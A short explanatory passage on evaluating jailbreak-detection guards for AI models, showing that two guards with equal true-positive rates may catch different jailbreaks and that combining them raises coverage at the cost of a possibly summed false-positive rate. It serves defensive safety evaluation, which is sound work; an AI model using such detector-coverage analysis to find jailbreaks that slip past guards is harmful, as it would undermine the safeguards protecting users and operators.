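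Two guards with equal TPRs can also catch different jailbreaks. If each catches 700 of 1,000, they might catch the same 700, or they might share only 400 and together catch all 1,000. In the second case, a company could run both and block whatever either one flags, though the combined FPR could be as high as the sum of the two. The table of disagreements shows how many jailbreaks only one guard catches, which can't be worked out from the TPRs and FPRs.
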